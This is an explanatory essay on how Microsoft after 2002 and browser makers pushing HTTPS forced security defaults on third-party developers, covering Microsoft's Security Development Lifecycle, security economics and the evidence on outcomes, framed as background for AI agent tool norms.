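# How platform vendors forced security defaults: Microsoft after 2002, the move to HTTPS, and what they suggest about AI agent tools

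## Why do insecure defaults persist, and what can a platform vendor do about them?

A platform vendor is a company whose product other companies' products must run on or pass through. Microsoft is one because programs from thousands of other firms run on Windows. Google is one because websites reach a large share of their visitors through its browser, Chrome. Anyone else who makes software or websites for the platform is a third-party developer. A default is how a product behaves when nobody changes its settings.

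Platform vendors have twice used their position to move many third-party developers toward better security. After January 2002, Microsoft overhauled how it developed Windows, then pressed other software makers to change their programs. Later, browser makers, led by Google with Chrome, put unencrypted websites at a disadvantage, while a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt gave away the certificates that encryption requires.

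In an AI agent, a language model takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending email. One claim is that a safety-minded company building those tools could set safe norms for its whole industry, much as Microsoft and the browser makers did for theirs. Whether that is plausible depends on why Microsoft and the browser makers had to push for secure defaults, and on what made their pushes effective.

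### How much a default decides

Home Wi-Fi routers offer some of the clearest measurements. Rajiv Shah and Christian Sandvig compared the settings of about 400,000 routers in an online database, and of 1,996 more in Chicago, with the settings the manufacturers had shipped. When a manufacturer set a default, 96 to 99 percent of users went along with it. When experts urged people to change those same settings, 28 to 57 percent did. (ianG (2013), in *RSA recommends against use of its own products*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, copied out the abstract.)

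For *Predictors of Home-Based Wireless Security*, Hottell, Carter and Deniszczuk (2006) drove around a small college town and logged 2,443 home routers, counting a router as secure if it used any encryption. A neighbourhood's income, education and housing density did not predict its share of secure routers, but the make of router did. 2Wire routers came with a wizard that guided buyers through secure setup, and 330 of 340 (97 percent) used encryption. So did 50 of 57 routers of a Linksys model whose secure setup took two button presses. Among all other routers, 55 percent did. All 340 2Wire routers still had their factory network names, which suggests that their owners were not enthusiasts. The study covered only one town, with many students, and routers were not assigned at random, but the 42-point gap between 2Wire and the other routers is hard to explain by differences among buyers.

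People still tend to keep default settings. In *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes*, Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2025) surveyed 392 people in 2023 and estimated that 91 percent of their routers ran on default settings. The researchers recruited participants through friends of friends, so the exact number is not very reliable.

### What an attacker can do to an HTTP page

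HTTP is the protocol that carries web pages between a browser and a server. Its original 1991 design did not address security (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018, *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*).

When someone in a café opens a local newspaper's site over HTTP on the shared Wi-Fi, the request leaves the laptop as readable text and crosses the café's router, the internet provider's network and several others. An attacker who controls any point on that path, or who tricks the laptop into sending its traffic through their own machine, can see which article the visitor requests. They can also copy the cookie that identifies a logged-in reader and use it to pose as that reader. They can alter the page on its way back by adding an advert, pointing a download link at malware or inserting a false login form. The browser cannot tell the altered page from the original.

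The intruder need not be a criminal. In *Why HTTPS matters*, Basques includes internet providers that insert advertisements into other people's pages, and notes that employees can reveal a health condition to their employer just by reading unprotected medical articles. So a site owner with "nothing sensitive" to protect still exposes visitors. Let's Encrypt's *Why All Websites Should Use HTTPS* compares plain HTTP to posting letters without an envelope, which slightly understates the risk because it leaves out how easily an intruder can change what the letter says.

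HTTPS is the same protocol inside an encrypted, authenticated connection. The encryption protocol that does this is TLS, formerly SSL. Rescorla, in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the July 2026 edition of the standard, lists three properties that should hold even against an attacker with complete control of the network:

- Confidentiality: only the two ends can see the data, although an eavesdropper can still see roughly how much of it there is.
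- Integrity: nobody can modify the data without detection.
- Authentication: the browser can verify which server it has reached.

The connection begins with a handshake. The browser sends a random number and one half of a key exchange, and the server replies with the other half. Each side uses the two halves to compute the same secret keys, which someone who only watched the exchange cannot do. The browser now has a private connection, but possibly to the man in the café. To prove its identity, the server sends its certificate, a signed file showing that an encryption key belongs to a given website name, and uses the matching private key to sign a record of the handshake so far. The attacker can send a copy of the newspaper's certificate, because certificates are public, but he cannot produce the signature without the private key.

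An attacker could make his own certificate in a newspaper's name, so browsers rely on certificate authorities (CAs), which are organisations they trust to issue certificates. The list of CAs that a browser or operating system trusts is its root store. Before issuing a certificate, a CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to put a particular file on the site. Some certificates also require business documents. If a certificate can't be traced to a CA in the root store, the browser warns the user.

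HTTPS protects data only in transit. *Understanding the Limitations of HTTPS* (2018) notes that if an attacker has broken into the server, HTTPS will deliver their malware intact and may hide it from a company gateway that scans only HTTP traffic.

Attackers usually break into a server through a vulnerability, a flaw that lets them make a program do something its makers did not intend. A patch changes the program to remove the flaw, but it helps only the machines that install it. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software of many web servers, affected an estimated 24 to 55 percent of popular HTTPS sites. According to Mirian and colleagues, sites that researchers notified patched 50 percent more than sites they did not notify, and many owners who replaced their certificates kept using the same exposed keys.

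### Why the market does not fix it

The standard economic explanation comes from *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), in which the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity is caused at least as much by bad incentives as by bad engineering. One of his examples was cash-machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer, who could almost never meet it. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud.

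Anderson began with network effects, which make software more valuable to each user as more people use it. Buyers choose the system with the most programs, and developers write for the system with the most buyers. These effects, together with low copying costs and high switching costs, tend to give one firm most of the market. A firm therefore gains more by releasing a product early than by fixing its flaws first. Anderson summed up the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and he thought it perfectly rational.

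A vendor competing to establish its platform tries even harder to attract developers than users, and strict security annoys developers. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator rights, so the controls often made no difference. Enforcing them would have made programs harder to write and the platform less attractive. In his retrospective *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) described the idea that caught his first audiences' attention, which was that Windows was insecure because Microsoft had to win over developers to beat the Mac and OS/2, and that careless engineering had little to do with it.

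The harm falls on other people. Anderson, borrowing an example from the economist Hal Varian, wrote that someone might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect their own computer but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using that computer to flood Amazon with traffic.

Buyers also cannot judge the quality of what they are paying for. Anderson used George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Sellers know which cars are good, but buyers don't, so they offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and when buyers notice that only bad cars are on sale, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, if customers cannot tell a secure program from an insecure one, a firm that spent an extra year on security cannot charge for it.

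Spending more time looking for bugs does not solve the defender's problem either. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, which leaves a 1 percent chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but his inputs produce the lower figures used here, which are worse for the defender.) One solution he saw was to fix a whole class of bugs at once. If half of the dangerous bugs are of the same type, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) might remove that half.

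Anderson built this explanation after the fact from examples and did not test it against rival explanations. It does account for why competent firms shipped insecure products for years and prospered, which would be puzzling if careless programmers were the cause.

### One site owner's sums

The decision to use HTTPS on a website is similar in some ways. Mirian and colleagues called HTTPS "an option, not a default". Each site owner had to know it existed, think it worthwhile, get a certificate, configure the server, renew the certificate before it expired, and make sure no image or script on the page still loaded over HTTP.

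In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) model users who adopt a security technology when its benefit to them exceeds its cost. The benefit grows as others adopt, so the first adopters would lose money and everyone waits, even when all would gain by moving together. HTTPS fits this model only in part, because one site can protect its visitors without waiting for any other site. The problem is that the site bears the cost while its visitors get the protection.

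In a made-up example, a small hobby shop's certificate costs $60 a year, and installing and renewing it takes five hours that the owner values at $20 each, so HTTPS costs $160. A thousand regular visitors would gain 20 cents each, or $200 in all, and the owner would gain $20 from the occasional customer who notices. HTTPS would be worth $220 in total, more than it costs, but the owner doesn't adopt it because only $20 of that goes to the shop.

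Now a browser starts to label the site insecure, and the owner expects to lose $90 of sales a year unless he encrypts it. Separately, a free certificate becomes available with software that installs and renews it, which cuts the cost of encrypting to two hours' work, or $40.

| Situation | Cost to the owner | Gain to the owner from encrypting | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | $160 | $20 | −$140 |
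| Browser penalty only | $160 | $110 | −$50 |
| Free certificate only | $40 | $20 | −$20 |
| Both | $40 | $110 | +$70 |

With only the penalty, the owner still does not encrypt. He loses $90 of sales, his visitors are no safer, and he has a grievance against the browser maker. With only the free certificate, he has no particular reason to spend the two hours. These results depend on the numbers. A penalty above $140 would have worked alone, and so would a setup that took less than $20 of his time. Because a higher penalty and an easier setup can substitute for each other, it is hard to tell afterwards which one led a given site to encrypt.

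### The vendor's levers

A platform vendor can change sums like these in six ways.

- It can fix its own product. This needs nobody else's consent, and a fix in a compiler or an operating system can protect other companies' programs too.
- It can change a default. Most users will follow, as the routers showed, but programs that relied on the old behaviour may break.
- It can warn users. Much depends on the design: one redesign of Chrome's warning about faulty HTTPS connections stopped 30 percent more users from clicking through, according to research that Mirian and colleagues cite. Chrome and Firefox also began marking HTTP pages themselves as "not secure", which embarrasses the site as well as informing the visitor.
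- It can withhold features. Basques lists camera and microphone access and offline apps among the browser functions that require HTTPS. A developer who wants them has to encrypt, and one who doesn't can carry on as before.
- It can refuse to run or trust something. A browser can block an HTTP script on an HTTPS page, or reject certificates from a CA outside its root store. Refusal is hard to use early on. Ozment and Schechter describe someone who receives an unsigned email and cannot tell a forgery from an honest message whose sender never adopted signatures. Rejecting every unsigned message would cut off all the honest ones. A browser that refused all HTTP pages while much of the web still used HTTP would have had the same problem.
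- It can subsidise compliance, with money, free tools or a reward elsewhere. Google announced that its search engine would rank HTTPS sites higher, a reward that was open to it only because it also owned the search engine.

All of these except subsidy can create work for third-party developers, which a vendor still competing for its market has good reason to avoid. Anderson's reasoning suggests that vendors are more likely to apply such pressure after they have won the market, when developers have no better alternative and insecurity has begun to hurt the vendor itself. He presented the paper in December 2001, and Microsoft changed course the following month.

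## What did Microsoft change in its own development after 2002, and why then?

Microsoft had people working on security before 2002, but they had little power. The Secure Windows Initiative, which Howard described in *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (2000), advised product teams on how to build and test safer software. Steve Lipner took over the group in 2001. He recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the group began with two or three people who were supposed to review all the code in Windows, an idea he called "completely naive".

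Christopher Budd joined Microsoft's team for handling reports of flaws in April 2001. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), he wrote that the team was part of the Windows Server marketing department and that its members kept a list of the reasons product groups gave for not fixing things. One reason was that nobody had found the flaw so far, so nobody would.

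### The pressure of 2001

On 13 July 2001, Microsoft learned of Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next), and within two weeks it had infected more than 300,000 Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. It got in through Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server software. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September and could also spread through email, shared files and downloads from websites.

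On 19 September the analyst firm Gartner advised companies that had suffered both worms to look immediately for alternatives to IIS. Gartner's John Pescatore conceded that rival web servers had flaws too, but complained that IIS patches arrived "almost weekly", which made IIS expensive to run (Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001)). Within two weeks a Toronto company was citing Gartner's advice to advertise a service that moved businesses from IIS to Apache, a free competitor (Starnix's *Toronto Firm Eases Web-Security Migration* (2001)).

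In eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*, a Microsoft spokesman called Gartner's advice extreme and said Nimda had not hurt customers who had installed every patch. Some customers sided with Microsoft, including an executive who told IT World Canada that infected companies might do better to replace their server administrators. He had a point, since patches against both worms had existed before either one struck. But when software needs a new patch nearly every week, many of its owners will always be behind.

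Few customers left. IIS lost market share from July to September, then gained a full percentage point in November and December and ended the year at 30.75 percent, according to figures Baseline (2002) took from the survey firm Netcraft.

Microsoft also thought it had done better with Windows XP, which went on sale that autumn. Within weeks the security company eEye reported a critical flaw in Universal Plug and Play, a feature that helps devices on a network find each other. A worm could have used the flaw, and Microsoft patched it just before Christmas. Lipner listed it with Code Red and Nimda when he explained the company's change of course in a 2010 talk, *The Security Development Lifecycle*.

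The US government was also complaining. In October 2001 John Gilligan, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, urged agencies to demand more secure software and be willing to pay for it, according to Route Fifty's *Gilligan urges agencies to push for safer software* (2001). By March 2002 he was chief information officer, with a technology budget of $6 billion a year, and had said publicly that Microsoft could lose the Air Force as a customer. *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* (Acohido, 2002) reported that threat two months after Microsoft had changed course, but counted Air Force criticism among the causes of the change.

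Gilligan did not leave either. The Air Force had been spending more on patching than on the software itself, according to SC Media's *How to cut patchwork… and save a cool $100m*, and in 2003 it began talks with Microsoft about combining its many contracts. The resulting deal covered about 525,000 computers, and Gilligan said security was the main reason for it (Lopez, in *New agreement will strengthen network security*).

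In Swoyer's *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (2002), IDC analyst Dan Kusnetzky said that users had been complaining loudly for quite some time and that he was surprised Microsoft was only now hearing them. So complaints alone do not explain why Microsoft acted in January 2002. Bill Gates, its chairman, gave a more commercial reason.

### The memo of 15 January 2002

In a memo to every full-time employee, Gates announced that Trustworthy Computing was now Microsoft's highest priority. By this he meant computing as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water and the telephone. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full.

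Much of the memo is about .NET, Microsoft's new platform for programs that work together over the internet. Gates warned that people would not use it if they did not trust it. This fits awkwardly with Anderson's account, in which a vendor neglects security while competing for a market and improves it after winning, because .NET had not yet won its market, though Windows had. Perhaps the businesses Microsoft hoped would buy .NET had just spent months cleaning up after worms, so poor security was now costing the company sales it wanted. Gates also mentioned the September 11 attacks, which had made people more nervous about critical infrastructure.

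Gates told employees to choose security when it conflicted with a new feature. He said products should be secure as shipped and customers should get fixes automatically. All developers would be trained in secure coding, and the Windows division, followed by the rest of the company, would carry out intensive security reviews.

The Register was sarcastic about this, particularly about Gates's praise for changes to the Outlook email program, which it said had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to extract. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the effort as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top and covered every product group.

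The plan for Windows came before the memo. In late 2001 the team building the core of .NET, between one and two thousand people, had worked only on security until they felt ready to ship. Lipner told Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that his group copied the idea for Windows and won approval from senior managers in December. That same month his colleague Michael Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had just co-written. By Howard's account, published in Microsoft's 2022 retrospective on the memo, Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read the book and loved it.

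### Two months without new features

In the last week of January 2002, about four people trained all 8,500 people who contributed to Windows, in separate courses for developers, testers and program managers. On 1 February they all stopped their normal work for what Microsoft called a security push.

Lipner's group had built a database so that an individual developer would sign off on each file in Windows. Teams looked for ways an attacker might get in, reviewed code, attacked their own software and switched off features that most people did not need. They gave top priority to the sample code that came with Windows, even though Windows never ran it, because outside developers copied it into their own programs with as few changes as possible. They also made small changes to defaults. Lipner discovered one when he shared a folder from a test version and could not copy files into it, because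 new shares were now read-only.

In July Gates told customers that the halt had taken nearly twice the 30 days Microsoft expected and had cost more than $100 million. *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002) reported these figures, though it dated the memo a year too early, to January 2001. The cost comes to about $12,000 per engineer, so most of it was presumably two months' pay. *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) gave a longer duration of 10 to 12 weeks. Between March and July the teams behind Office, SQL Server, Exchange and other products held their own pushes, each lasting one to two months. By April 2003 Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, was citing a $200 million investment in Trustworthy Computing, according to MCP Magazine's *Viewpoint* (2003).

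The push was less orderly than these figures suggest. Lipner later said that people did not talk about how chaotic it was. He said the trainers were only one step ahead of the developers, and called their methods for analysing threats "pretty awful". He thought one of the biggest mistakes was trying to turn ordinary developers into penetration testers, who break into software to find its weaknesses, because most developers would never be good at it.

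### Making it permanent

Two more worms followed in 2003, Slammer in January and Blaster in August. Budd judged them even more damaging than the worms of 2001. They also helped Lipner's group argue for more security work. The pushes had improved the products enough for the group to claim that it knew what to do, and the continuing attacks showed that the work was unfinished.

Security pushes also came too late in a product's development. Microsoft held the first one when Windows Server 2003 was nearly finished because that was when the order came. At that stage, engineers can fix code but can't easily change the design. Lipner wanted security work to begin when a team first planned a product.

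He put this to Microsoft's senior leaders in 2004. The discussion ended early, and Lipner remembers Ballmer closing it with "we're not going to discuss it anymore". The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a mandatory sequence of security steps for building and releasing software, took effect on 1 July 2004. Lipner is the main witness to these events and was the SDL's chief advocate, so he may overstate how directly the worms led to it.

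*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes a process that covered any software that would handle personal or sensitive information, run inside an organisation or connect to a network. Games for young children, such as the *Magic School Bus* series, were exempt, but they still must not weaken the security of the computer they ran on. In November 2005 Microsoft announced the first products to go through the whole process, including Visual Studio 2005 and SQL Server 2005.

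### One buffer overflow, stage by stage

Suppose a Microsoft programmer is writing a viewer for photos received by email. Each file contains a title. The programmer reserves 64 bytes of memory for the title and copies it in with strcpy, a standard C function that copies until the end of the text, whether or not the text fits.

In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside memory for, such as a photograph with a 500-character title. The extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, including the address of the code that the program will run next. If the attacker chooses those characters well, the program runs the attacker's code. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) gave Microsoft several chances to stop this kind of attack.

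Training might prevent the bug altogether, since a programmer who had taken a security course would probably check the length of the title first. Microsoft required engineers working on SDL software to take such a course every year, because it could not rely on universities to have taught them security. Howard complained in *How Do They Do It?* that students learned how security features work, such as the internal structure of the DES cipher, but not the more useful fact that its keys had become far too short.

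In the requirements stage, before anyone wrote code, the product team would ask the central security team for an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy". The adviser would make sure a program that opened files from strangers had reviewers and a list of conditions to meet before release.

During design, the team would draw up a threat model. For each component, they would list what was worth protecting, how an attacker could reach it, how likely that was and what would prevent it. They would see from the viewer's model that anyone with an email account could send it a file, so they would review and test the code that read the title first. They might also run the viewer with few privileges to limit what a successful attacker could gain. The security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the SDL. Lipner and Howard acknowledged that this was an opinion, because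 bugs prevented by good design never appear in the statistics.

Microsoft had banned strcpy and dozens of similar functions in new code, in favour of versions such as strcpy_s, which also take the size of the destination buffer and stop if the text will not fit. If a programmer used strcpy anyway, PREfast, a static analysis tool that examines source code without running it, might flag it, and the team would have to fix it. For Windows Vista, each team's code had to pass these checks before entering the main copy of Windows (Lambert (2006)). A colleague would also read the code.

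In case everyone missed the bug, Microsoft required teams to turn on a compiler option called /GS, which made such bugs much harder to exploit. It puts a secret value next to the address that an attacker wants to overwrite and checks that value before the program uses the address. The long title would change the value, and the viewer would shut down before it could run the attacker's code.

Fuzz testing was the next chance to catch a mistake. Testers take a valid photograph, corrupt it repeatedly by changing random bytes, making numbers too large, or removing the marker that ends a piece of text, and watch what happens when the viewer opens each copy. A title with no end marker would probably crash the viewer. Fuzzing can find mistakes that code analysis misses, but testers have to set it up separately for every file format and can only try so many files. The team would then hold its own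 security push, which would also cover old code from earlier versions.

Two to six months before the viewer was finished, the central security team would carry out the Final Security Review. Its members asked questions such as whether the program accepted connections from strangers and which protocols the viewer team had fuzzed. They also reread reports of bugs that the viewer team had decided not to fix. For example, a tester might have reported that long titles crashed the viewer, and a developer might have closed the report because no normal photograph has a 500-character title. A reviewer should recognise that crash as a possible security flaw. If the review found many such bugs, the viewer team was supposed to find out why the earlier stages had missed them.

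When someone found a flaw after release, Microsoft had to patch it. Staff also recorded whether the design or the code was at fault and which tests or tools could have found the flaw. They used these records to revise the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), at first twice a year.

In March 2007, an overflow came to light in the code that displays animated cursors. It affected Windows Vista, which Microsoft had built under the SDL. Adrian Stone, who managed the case, admitted in *SDL Lessons learned from MS07-017* (2007) that it was fair to ask why the process had not caught it.

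Howard explained how the bug had been missed in *Lessons learned from the Animated Cursor Security Bug*. The code was older than the SDL and was already in Windows 2000. The Vista teams had replaced more than 140,000 calls to banned functions, but memcpy, another copying function, was not on the banned list, and analysis tools have difficulty spotting mistakes with it. Fuzzing had also missed the bug.

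Vista also had address space layout randomization (ASLR), which moves a program's parts around in memory so that an attacker has to guess where they are. A wrong guess normally crashes the program and ends the attack, but this code caught its own errors and carried on, so the attacker could guess again (Redmond Magazine's *News Analysis* (2007)). The stages could all fail on the same piece of old code, so they are less independent than they look when listed.

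### What gave the process its authority

Most of these techniques were not new to the Secure Windows Initiative, which had offered training, tools and reviews since 2000 but had no way to make busy product teams use them. In *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture* (2008), Howard wrote that a large software company makes big changes only "when the boss says you have to do so". Budd, who had spent 2001 arguing with product groups, said the memo ended their resistance. In Computerworld's *Gates pushed change in security culture at Microsoft* (2008), Pescatore, the Gartner analyst who had told companies to consider leaving IIS, said Microsoft also changed how it judged its product managers and how it decided software was ready to release.

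The Final Security Review gave the security team a say in whether a product was released. Howard wrote that each review ended in a choice between releasing the software and reworking parts of it. Lipner and Howard more cautiously said that the review was "not simply a pass/fail exercise" and that it gave the product team and top management an assessment of how well the software was likely to withstand attack. The reviewers' power to hold back a product therefore probably depended on executives' support. The early reviews did have some force, since the one for Windows Server 2003 significantly changed the settings that product shipped with.

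The security team stayed small relative to the number of engineers. Its advisers helped product teams solve their own problems, and responsibility for secure code stayed with the people who wrote it.

When Microsoft extended the SDL to all its products, many product teams complained that it was designed around Windows. Microsoft kept a single SDL but let the requirements vary by type of product. The SDL also assumed a long project with a beginning and an end, which didn't suit teams that worked in cycles of a few weeks. In their version, the most critical requirements applied in every cycle, some applied only once, and the rest applied in rotation.

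The SDL's requirements could also be excessive. Lipner called the first version "pretty rough", and from October 2007 Microsoft updated it once a year instead of twice, partly to leave more time for building tools and making them easier to use. He advised his successor to be strict about what went into the SDL. Microsoft had more than 30,000 people in development roles, so a rule that took each of them an hour would take more than 30,000 hours in total.

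### How the SDL has changed

Microsoft's 2022 retrospective describes how the company adapted the SDL beyond Windows for Linux and macOS, open-source software, and cloud services, which Microsoft must operate securely as well as build securely. Microsoft kept threat modelling and code analysis but reworked both for teams that release updates continuously. Newer tools automatically checked code for problems specific to online services. Microsoft also added material on artificial intelligence and machine learning, which Mark Cartwright, a security manager at the company, said brought "a whole new set of attack vectors".

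## Did Microsoft's products become safer?

Microsoft publishes a security bulletin with each patch, describing the flaw and rating its severity. The company's first evidence that its 2002 security work had worked was a drop in the number of bulletins. In March 2004, Gates told customers that Windows 2000 had needed 40 "critical" or "important" bulletins in its first 320 days on the market, while Windows Server 2003, the first version to go through a security push, had needed 9, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gates Makes Case for Progress by Microsoft on Security* (2004).

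Microsoft made a similar comparison for its SQL Server database and Exchange mail server. Both were already on sale, so each team released the changes from its security push in a service pack (a bundle of updates), and Microsoft counted bulletins over equal periods before and after the release. In 2008 Jeff Jones, a security strategy director at the company, compared Windows XP with Vista.

| Comparison | Period | Older version | Newer version |
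|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, critical or important bulletins | First 320 days of each | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, bulletins | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, bulletins | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Windows XP and Vista, flaws fixed | First year of each | 65 | 36 |
| Windows XP and Vista, known flaws not yet fixed | End of first year | 54 | 30 |
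| Windows XP Service Pack 2 and Vista, flaws fixed | Calendar year 2007 | 56 | 45 |

IIS, the web server that Code Red had exploited, improved most. Microsoft released IIS 6 with Windows Server 2003 and issued one security bulletin for it in the next two years, about a component that was not installed by default. The total number of bulletins for Microsoft products also fell, from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004, according to Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*.

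Chance is a poor explanation for these numbers, even though some of them are small. If each of the eight Exchange bulletins had been equally likely to come before or after the service pack, a split at least as favourable as seven to one would occur about 3.5 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for SQL Server is about 1 percent. A better objection is that people tend to find the easiest flaws in a product first, so bulletins might have become rarer even without a security push. This does not apply to the two versions of Windows, because Microsoft counted both from their release. Lipner and Howard still thought it "premature" in 2005 to claim conclusively that the SDL worked.

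### Why the counts can mislead

Microsoft found many of the flaws itself, rated their severity and counted them. It had three severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, and later added "important" between "critical" and "moderate". To compare the two versions, staff re-rated the old bulletins under the new system. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) says they did this objectively, but does not list the new ratings. Counting advisories of every severity avoids the need for re-rating. CNET reported that over six months Microsoft issued 32 advisories for Windows 2000 and 14 for its successor, a smaller drop than Gates's but still more than half.

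A critic using the name security curmudgeon (2004) replied in *Re: Security a work in progress for Microsoft* that these numbers "mean absolutely nothing". He accused Microsoft, without giving examples, of silently including fixes for serious flaws in patches for flaws that had made the news. Silent fixes would distort the comparison only if they had become more common since 2000. That is possible, because Microsoft's own staff were now looking harder for flaws and could fix what they found without telling anyone.

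The number of flaws found also depends on how hard outsiders look. In Anderson's million-bug example, more testing finds more flaws, so a product that nobody tests appears to have none. One sceptic told SC Magazine that he knew of no business or government body running Vista, which gave attackers little reason to study it. But bug hunters in 2007 probably had better tools than in XP's first year, so they may have found a larger share of Vista's flaws than of XP's.

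The choice of comparison matters just as much. Jones's first report compared Vista with the original 2001 release of XP and found about half as many flaws in Vista. Users objected that most people now ran XP Service Pack 2, a 2004 release with much better security. Jones then compared Vista with Service Pack 2 for 2007 and found only 20 percent fewer fixes in Vista, or 28 percent fewer for critical and important flaws, according to Computerworld's *Microsoft ballyhoos Vista's lower patch count*. Howard had claimed a month or so earlier that Vista was on track for a reduction of about 50 percent against Service Pack 2. The smaller gap does not necessarily count against the SDL, since Service Pack 2 had also benefited from Microsoft's new security work.

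Jones conceded that patch counts could not measure how secure a system was. Gartner analyst Pescatore thought it more useful to ask what attackers were targeting and how much trouble each patch caused, according to Computerworld's *Microsoft: Vista 'most secure Windows'*. Howard defended vulnerability counts as "the only concrete metric we have".

### Infection rates

Microsoft had another measure, based on its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which scans Windows computers for malware. Microsoft's Security Intelligence Reports gave the number of computers the tool had cleaned for every thousand times it ran. Because this is a rate, a version of Windows does not look worse merely for having more users.

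Wilson's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later* reports that Vista had 60 percent fewer infections than XP Service Pack 2 in the first half of 2007. After Windows 7 came out, Tom's Hardware reported quarterly infection rates of 15.9 per thousand for XP Service Pack 3, 7.5 for Vista Service Pack 2 and 3.8 for the 32-bit version of Windows 7. The rate for the 64-bit version was 2.5, and Microsoft suggested that it might be lower partly because that version appealed to more technical people. Differences between users probably explain some of the gap between XP and Windows 7 too, but probably not all of it, since XP's rate was more than four times as high.

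The pattern broke in the last quarter of 2013, when Microsoft's tool cleaned 25.9 of every thousand Windows 7 computers and 24.2 of every thousand running XP, according to Graham Cluley's *Your Windows 7 PC is more likely to have malware*. Vista's rate was 32.4. Microsoft blamed the malware Rotbrow, which relied on deception. TechRadar's *Windows 7 and Vista 'more at risk' to viruses than XP* quotes Microsoft as saying the rise did not indicate how secure the operating systems were, since "deceptive tactics can trick anyone".

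That is reasonable, but a low infection rate doesn't prove that an operating system is secure either. A year later Vista's rate had fallen 84 percent to 5.2, though Microsoft had replaced Vista long before. The rate for Windows 8.1 was 1.3, according to Rains in *Latest data shows newer versions of Windows have lower malware infection rates*. Newer versions had consistently lower rates over most of these years, which is better evidence than any one quarter's figures.

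Patching also contributed. In the two years after Microsoft stopped supporting XP Service Pack 2, computers running it had an infection rate 66 percent higher than those running Service Pack 3, which still received patches, according to Microsoft's *New cybersecurity report details risk of running unsupported software* (2013). People who don't install a service pack may be careless in other ways, so patches may not account for the whole difference.

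### Schneier's seven tests

A week after Gates's 2002 memo, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's site carried a list of changes by which outsiders could judge whether Microsoft meant it. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) asked Microsoft to:

1. separate data from code, so that opening an email or a document could not run a program;
2. install as few features as possible by default;
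3. split bundled services, so that customers could install only those they needed;
4. build software in which one bug would not give an attacker everything;
5. keep records that let customers see what their systems were doing;
6. publish new protocols at least a year before using them;
7. reward outside researchers and submit to independent reviews.

Microsoft came closest to Schneier's recommendations in its defaults. He wanted unneeded features left uninstalled, not just switched off. The only IIS 6 bulletin in two years concerned a component that Microsoft did not install by default.

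Microsoft also made progress on the fourth test. Schneier had complained that too many server programs ran with administrator rights, so one flaw could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Vista made it easier for people to work without those rights. According to Wilson, 12 of Vista's first 23 bulletins described a lower impact on people who did so. Schneier also wanted Microsoft to abandon the central customer databases it planned for .NET, because breaching one would do too much damage. Over the next two decades, Microsoft moved much of its business to the cloud, where it holds far more customer data than it did in 2002.

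On the seventh, relations with researchers improved. Thor Larholm, who often found bugs in Microsoft's products, praised the company in 2004, although the critic known as security curmudgeon noted that Larholm's employer listed Microsoft as a client. The Associated Press had reported in 2002 that Microsoft would tie engineers' raises and bonuses to security, which Schneier considered the best way to change its culture. Yet in 2024 Microsoft presented linking performance evaluations to security as a new measure, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says that it is making progress in its Secure Future Initiative*. The earlier link had presumably lapsed or never had much effect.

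Bulletin counts and infection rates provide little evidence about the first and sixth tests. The third and fifth became relevant again years later, when attackers got into Microsoft's products in ways anticipated in Schneier's list.

### After the central group closed

In September 2014 Microsoft stopped running Trustworthy Computing as a separate group. Its head, Scott Charney, moved with his team into the division that built cloud products, and some privacy staff went elsewhere. In Microsoft's *Looking Forward* he said that he had designed the change and that his team would still run the SDL for the whole company. He argued that a process for boxed software with a three-year release cycle no longer suited cloud services. The SDL survived, but Charney was defending his own decision, and his account doesn't show whether security staff kept as much influence over product teams.

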